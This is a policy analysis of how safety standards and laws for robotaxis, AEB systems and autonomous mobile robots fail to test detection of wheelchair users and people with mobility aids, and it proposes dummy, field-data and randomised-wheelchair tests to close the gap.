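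Companies can look for safety problems without waiting for injuries, because a robotaxi's log covers every person it passes, including those it never came close to hitting. Judging by the audit of street images, a fleet that passes a million people will encounter several hundred wheelchair users. The company could measure how far away the car was when it first tracked each wheelchair user, how hard it braked and how much room it left, then compare these figures with those for people on foot in similar places. As with the search for training examples, annotators would have to look for wheelchair users in the raw recordings, not just in the detector's output.

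## What safety tests and laws require

Companies could check how well their vehicles and robots detect people with mobility aids, but the main safety tests don't require it. Car tests use standing dummies that carry nothing, and the standard test for driverless trucks uses two cylinders. Laws on automated driving set general safety goals and mostly leave the choice of tests to manufacturers and regulators. The nearest thing to an exception is an optional part of Euro NCAP's car rating, worth about a tenth of a point out of 60.

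### A dummy that stands and walks

Most pedestrian tests for cars use dummies built to an international specification, ISO 19206-2, which covers only targets that represent an adult or a child (ISO, 2018). The adult dummy is about 1.8 metres tall and the child dummy about 1.15 metres. Both must look like a person to cameras and radar, and both are soft enough for a car to hit without serious damage. Neither dummy is seated or has a wheelchair, walking frame, crutch or cane.

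A car that brakes in time for the child dummy can detect someone as low as a wheelchair user, because the dummy is shorter than a seated adult (about 1.3 metres). But the dummy stands upright on two separate legs with no wheels in front of them, so it doesn't test whether the car can recognise the shape of a person in a wheelchair.

A test dummy's moving legs may make it easier for a car to recognise. In a real step, one foot stays still on the ground while the body passes over it. Joseph Kelly, chief engineer at Dynamic Research, told Vehicle Dynamics International that reproducing this can determine whether an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system categorises the dummy as a pedestrian. His company helped develop a dummy with actively moving knees, so it has an interest in realistic dummies. But if he is right, a car could pass every current test partly by recognising a stride, which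 a person in a powered wheelchair doesn't have.

The specification has been due for revision at ISO since October 2024, so the committee could add a seated target without starting a new standard.

### Three tests for cars

UN Regulation 152 sets the approval test for AEB in Europe and many other countries. FMVSS 127 is the American safety standard for AEB. Euro NCAP is a consumer programme that gives cars star ratings, and manufacturers have no legal duty to do well in it.

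| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummies | Pedestrian | Adult and child | Adult and child |
| Car's speed, person crossing | 20 to 60 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Dummy's speed | 5 km/h | 5 or 8 km/h | 5 or 8 km/h |
| Light | Day | Day and night | Day and night |
| To pass | Brake hard enough to stay below a set impact speed | Avoid all contact | Full points for avoiding contact, fewer for a slow impact |
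| Seated dummy or mobility aid | No | No | No |

The Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft of *Australian Design Rule 98/02* reproduces the UN text with amendments up to January 2026. It defines a pedestrian target only as a soft target "that represents a pedestrian". The required performance applies only when the person is in full view and crosses at right angles at no more than 5 km/h, so it does not cover a wheelchair user who comes out from behind a parked car.

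The regulation does allow wider tests. If conditions differ from the listed ones, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it responds. The manufacturer must demonstrate this, and the approval authority's engineers may test it themselves. The draft states this explicitly for collisions with other cars, and the pedestrian rules have long had a similar clause. An authority could use that clause to request a test with a wheelchair, but it doesn't have to.

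A UN working group is now revising the regulation. Its *Terms of reference for a new AEBS informal working group*, on GlobalAutoRegs, cover pedestrians at night, higher speeds, more points of impact and false braking, but not mobility aids. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group met in Tokyo in November 2026, discussed dummy specifications and planned for the new version to enter into force in September 2028. That date looks optimistic, because the *Draft work plan for the new AEBS informal working group* (2026) schedules the group to submit its formal text only that month.

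The American rule sets stricter performance requirements but does not cover a broader range of people. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirms that all new light vehicles must have pedestrian AEB, and corrects an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian. According to NIST, the rule incorporates ISO specifications for the dummies by reference. As adopted in 2024, the rule gave manufacturers five years to comply. Streetsblog NYC's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) cites tests by the insurers' institute IIHS in which only 11 per cent of the systems on 2023 models avoided a standard dummy in every condition.

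### A tenth of a point for unusual pedestrians

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) has the widest range of pedestrian tests. The adult dummy walks or runs across the road, walks along it ahead of the car, or crosses a side road as the car turns. The child dummy comes out from behind two parked cars, as a wheelchair user might, but it has no wheelchair footrests to enter the lane before its body. The manufacturer predicts its car's performance at each speed and point of impact, and the laboratory checks a random selection of these predictions, usually with three runs per scenario in the standard range and two in a harder range.

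Euro NCAP also gives points for "robustness", meaning that the system still works when the scene changes. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out track tests with bins, bollards, lamp posts, glare and two parked bicycles beside the pedestrian's path. These tests vary the surroundings but not the pedestrian. One variation in the main protocol slows the dummy by 2 km/h, to 3 km/h for a walking adult, which is relevant to people with walking frames. Someone who crosses at half a metre per second (1.8 km/h) is slower than that dummy.

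Two of the robustness items concern the person. "Type" means a different kind of road user from the usual dummy, and "appearance" means a different colour, shape or set of accessories. The protocol's examples of "type" are lorries in place of cars and a standing e-scooter in place of a bicycle, with none for pedestrians. A wheelchair user would be an obvious choice, but the manufacturer can choose someone else.

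Neither item involves a track test. The manufacturer submits evidence from its own driving. In its *Field Data Template* (2026), Euro NCAP asks for at least three clips of 3 to 5 seconds showing that the system classified the road user. The manufacturer also declares that the car's avoidance strategy stays the same for these people. The form has boxes for detection rate and classification accuracy, but manufacturers may leave some empty, and Euro NCAP sets no minimum. It says the aim is to see whether the manufacturer made reasonable efforts, not to compare figures.

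So a company could submit three good clips of wheelchair users from a system that misses a fifth of them, or three clips of people in long coats. The reward is small either way. Pedestrian robustness is worth 0.25 points in the tests along the road, 0.25 in the turning tests and 0.5 in the crossing tests. Euro NCAP divides these points equally among the 7, 9 and 10 items that apply:

0.25 ÷ 7 + 0.25 ÷ 9 + 0.5 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.11 points

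That is the most a manufacturer can earn for "type", out of 60 points for avoiding frontal collisions. "Appearance" is worth the same.

### What two cylinders represent

Driverless trucks carry goods in factories, warehouses and the service areas of some hospitals. Their standard, ISO 3691-4, uses two test pieces for person detection:

- A cylinder 7 centimetres in diameter and 40 centimetres high stands upright in the truck's path. It represents the lower leg of someone standing.
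- A cylinder 20 centimetres in diameter and 60 centimetres long lies across the path. It represents someone on the floor.

The truck has to stop before any rigid part of it touches them.

Many such machines detect people with a 2D lidar. To detect the cylinder lying on the floor, its laser plane must be less than 20 centimetres high. Suppose a robot's scanner is at 15 centimetres and the robot passes both tests. Using typical dimensions for the equipment, this is how it would do with parts of a mobility aid or its user:

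| In the robot's path | What the scanner records | Do the tests imply detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Shins of a seated person with low footrests | Two objects about as wide as the upright cylinder | Mostly |
| Footplate 10 cm above the floor | The shoe or ankle above it, 10 to 20 cm further back | Not of the footplate itself |
| Leg on a raised legrest, 45 cm high | Nothing, because the plane passes underneath | No |
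| Crutch, 2.2 cm thick | A few points at most | No |
| Large wheelchair wheel from the side | Two pieces of tyre about 4 cm wide, and some spokes | No, though the frame and small front wheels usually add points |

A scanner can miss a crutch if its measurement points are too far apart. A scanner that measures every half degree has points 3.5 centimetres apart at a distance of 4 metres. Two points land on the 7-centimetre test cylinder, while a crutch is hit by one point in about 63 per cent of positions and by none in the rest. Better scanners measure at smaller intervals, but developers often set them to ignore objects narrower than the test cylinder, because dust and reflections also produce isolated points.

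In most of these cases the robot would still detect some part of the person, but it would overestimate the distance to the nearest part. Someone on crutches may plant the tips 30 centimetres ahead of their feet, so a robot that stops 20 centimetres short of their legs has already hit a crutch they were leaning on. The error can be larger with the raised legrest, because the nearest thing the scanner can detect may be a front wheel more than half a metre behind the foot.

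Many newer robots have a 3D lidar or depth cameras, which can detect all these parts, but the cylinder tests don't require robots to detect them. A developer could test for this by adding three cheap objects: a thin upright tube, a plate 10 centimetres above the floor, and a horizontal cylinder at knee height with nothing beneath it.

ISO 3691-4 leaves trucks in public areas to ISO 13482, which began in 2014 as a standard for personal care robots. ISO 13482 would apply to a robot that guides hospital visitors, for example. It relies mainly on risk assessment, in which the manufacturer lists the people and objects the robot could harm and then has to show that the robot detects them or is harmless to them. A careful manufacturer of a hospital robot would list people with walking frames, since the robot is meant to work around them. But the result depends on what the manufacturer lists and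 how it chooses to test the robot.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, has the broadest wording. It requires autonomous mobile machines either to work in an enclosed area or to have devices that detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk to people. This plainly covers a person in a wheelchair and arguably covers a crutch. The regulation sets no test, so manufacturers will mostly rely on technical standards such as the two above to show that they comply.

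State and city rules govern delivery robots on American sidewalks. A typical state law limits the robot's weight and speed, requires brakes and insurance, and makes it give way to pedestrians. A robot can't give way to wheelchair users without detecting them, so the law in effect requires detection. But companies generally don't have to show before deployment that their robots can detect wheelchair users, and a breach becomes known only when someone complains or gets hurt.

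### Laws on automated driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to a general safety requirement covering all road users. The government must write a statement of safety principles designed so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A careful driver notices wheelchair users, so the principle covers them. But an average over all road users could hide a worse record for wheelchair users, so the principles would need to require that no group be worse off. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

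The Act mentions disabled people most directly in its rules on automated taxis and buses. Authorities that grant permits must consider whether a service will help people learn how to design for older and disabled passengers, and operators must report on what they do for these passengers, but neither duty covers disabled people crossing in front of the vehicle.

At the UN, countries have adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists it among new regulations, most of which are due to enter into force on 28 January 2027. The regulation combines audits of the manufacturer's safety case (its structured argument that the vehicle is safe) with track tests, road tests and later monitoring. This approach suits rare road users better than tests with a fixed dummy because auditors can ask for evidence on wheelchair users, though they may not. A UN group expects to amend the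 regulation at least twice, with final proposals due by January 2029. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles include test scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists.

American states ask for less evidence in advance. California requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars to certify that it has tested them and is satisfied they are safe. Arizona and Texas mainly require a statement that the vehicle can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. A state official could ask a company for its miss rate with wheelchair users, but a company can get a permit without having measured it.

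Disability law fills little of this gap. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids discrimination by public bodies and by businesses that serve the public, so it can require a taxi company to carry a wheelchair user, but it sets no standard for the sensors on passing cars. It has more force on pavements, which cities must keep accessible. A city could face a claim if it licenses robots that regularly block wheelchair users. In Britain, public bodies must have due regard to equality for disabled people when they make decisions, including when ministers write the safety principles. They must therefore consider wheelchair users, but they don't have to adopt any particular test.

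### Should cars have to pass a wheelchair test?

The best argument for a dedicated test is that nobody outside the companies knows how well production vehicles detect people with mobility aids. Even a modest track test would produce the first public figures. It would also give manufacturers a reason to collect training images they may otherwise never collect.

Adding a wheelchair user to Euro NCAP's frontal collision tests would require few extra track runs, which weakens the objection about cost. A full set of random checks under the protocol takes about 129 runs, 50 of them with pedestrians. A wheelchair user crossing by day would add five runs, or 4 per cent, and repeating the test at night would add another five.

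Developing the dummy would cost more. It needs wheels that reflect radar like metal but don't damage the car. Engineers have solved a very similar problem for bicycles. *Development of test scenarios and bicyclist surrogate* (Yi, Chien and colleagues, 2018) describes building both the dummy and the tests for bicycle AEB. Bicycle dummies now have an ISO specification, and Euro NCAP and UN Regulation 152 include them. A wheelchair should be easier to move along a track than a bicycle because it is slower and doesn't have to balance.

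A more serious difficulty is that there are too many variants for any laboratory to test them all. People use manual and powered chairs, scooters, frames, crutches and canes, with and without companions. A few representative cases could be enough, since pedestrians also vary enormously and Euro NCAP tests with only two dummies. A sensible start would be an occupied manual wheelchair seen from the side, and an adult bent over a walking frame moving at 2 km/h. Canes are less urgent, because the detectors that mislabelled cane users in Graz still found nearly all of them.

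Manufacturers might also tune their software to the dummy. This is a real concern because the network in X-World did much worse on wheelchair designs that were not in its training data. If the test used a single official wheelchair, a pass would prove little about any other. A laboratory could instead keep six different wheelchairs and pick three at random on the day of the test. A car that fails with one of the six would then have an even chance of being tested with it, so manufacturers would be safer preparing for wheelchairs in general than hoping that one isn't picked.

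Real wheelchair users could also take part safely by crossing well ahead of a parked or slow-moving car while it records sensor data. The manufacturer could then run its detector on the recordings under supervision. This would cover far more people and equipment than a set of dummies. It would test only detection, so the braking test would still be needed.

A car that brakes for any solid object should pass a wheelchair test easily, so the test would put little burden on its maker, even though some engineers would say such a car doesn't need it. False braking is a harder problem. A car tuned to stop for anything low with wheels may also stop for a pushchair or a shopping trolley waiting safely at the kerb. The test should therefore include runs where the car should keep going, such as past an empty wheelchair on the pavement. Euro NCAP already reserves the right to run tests of this kind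 on cars that brake very strongly.

Without waiting for a new dummy, Euro NCAP could name wheelchair users and people with walking frames in its field data form and require manufacturers to report the detection rate for them and how many different people they recorded.
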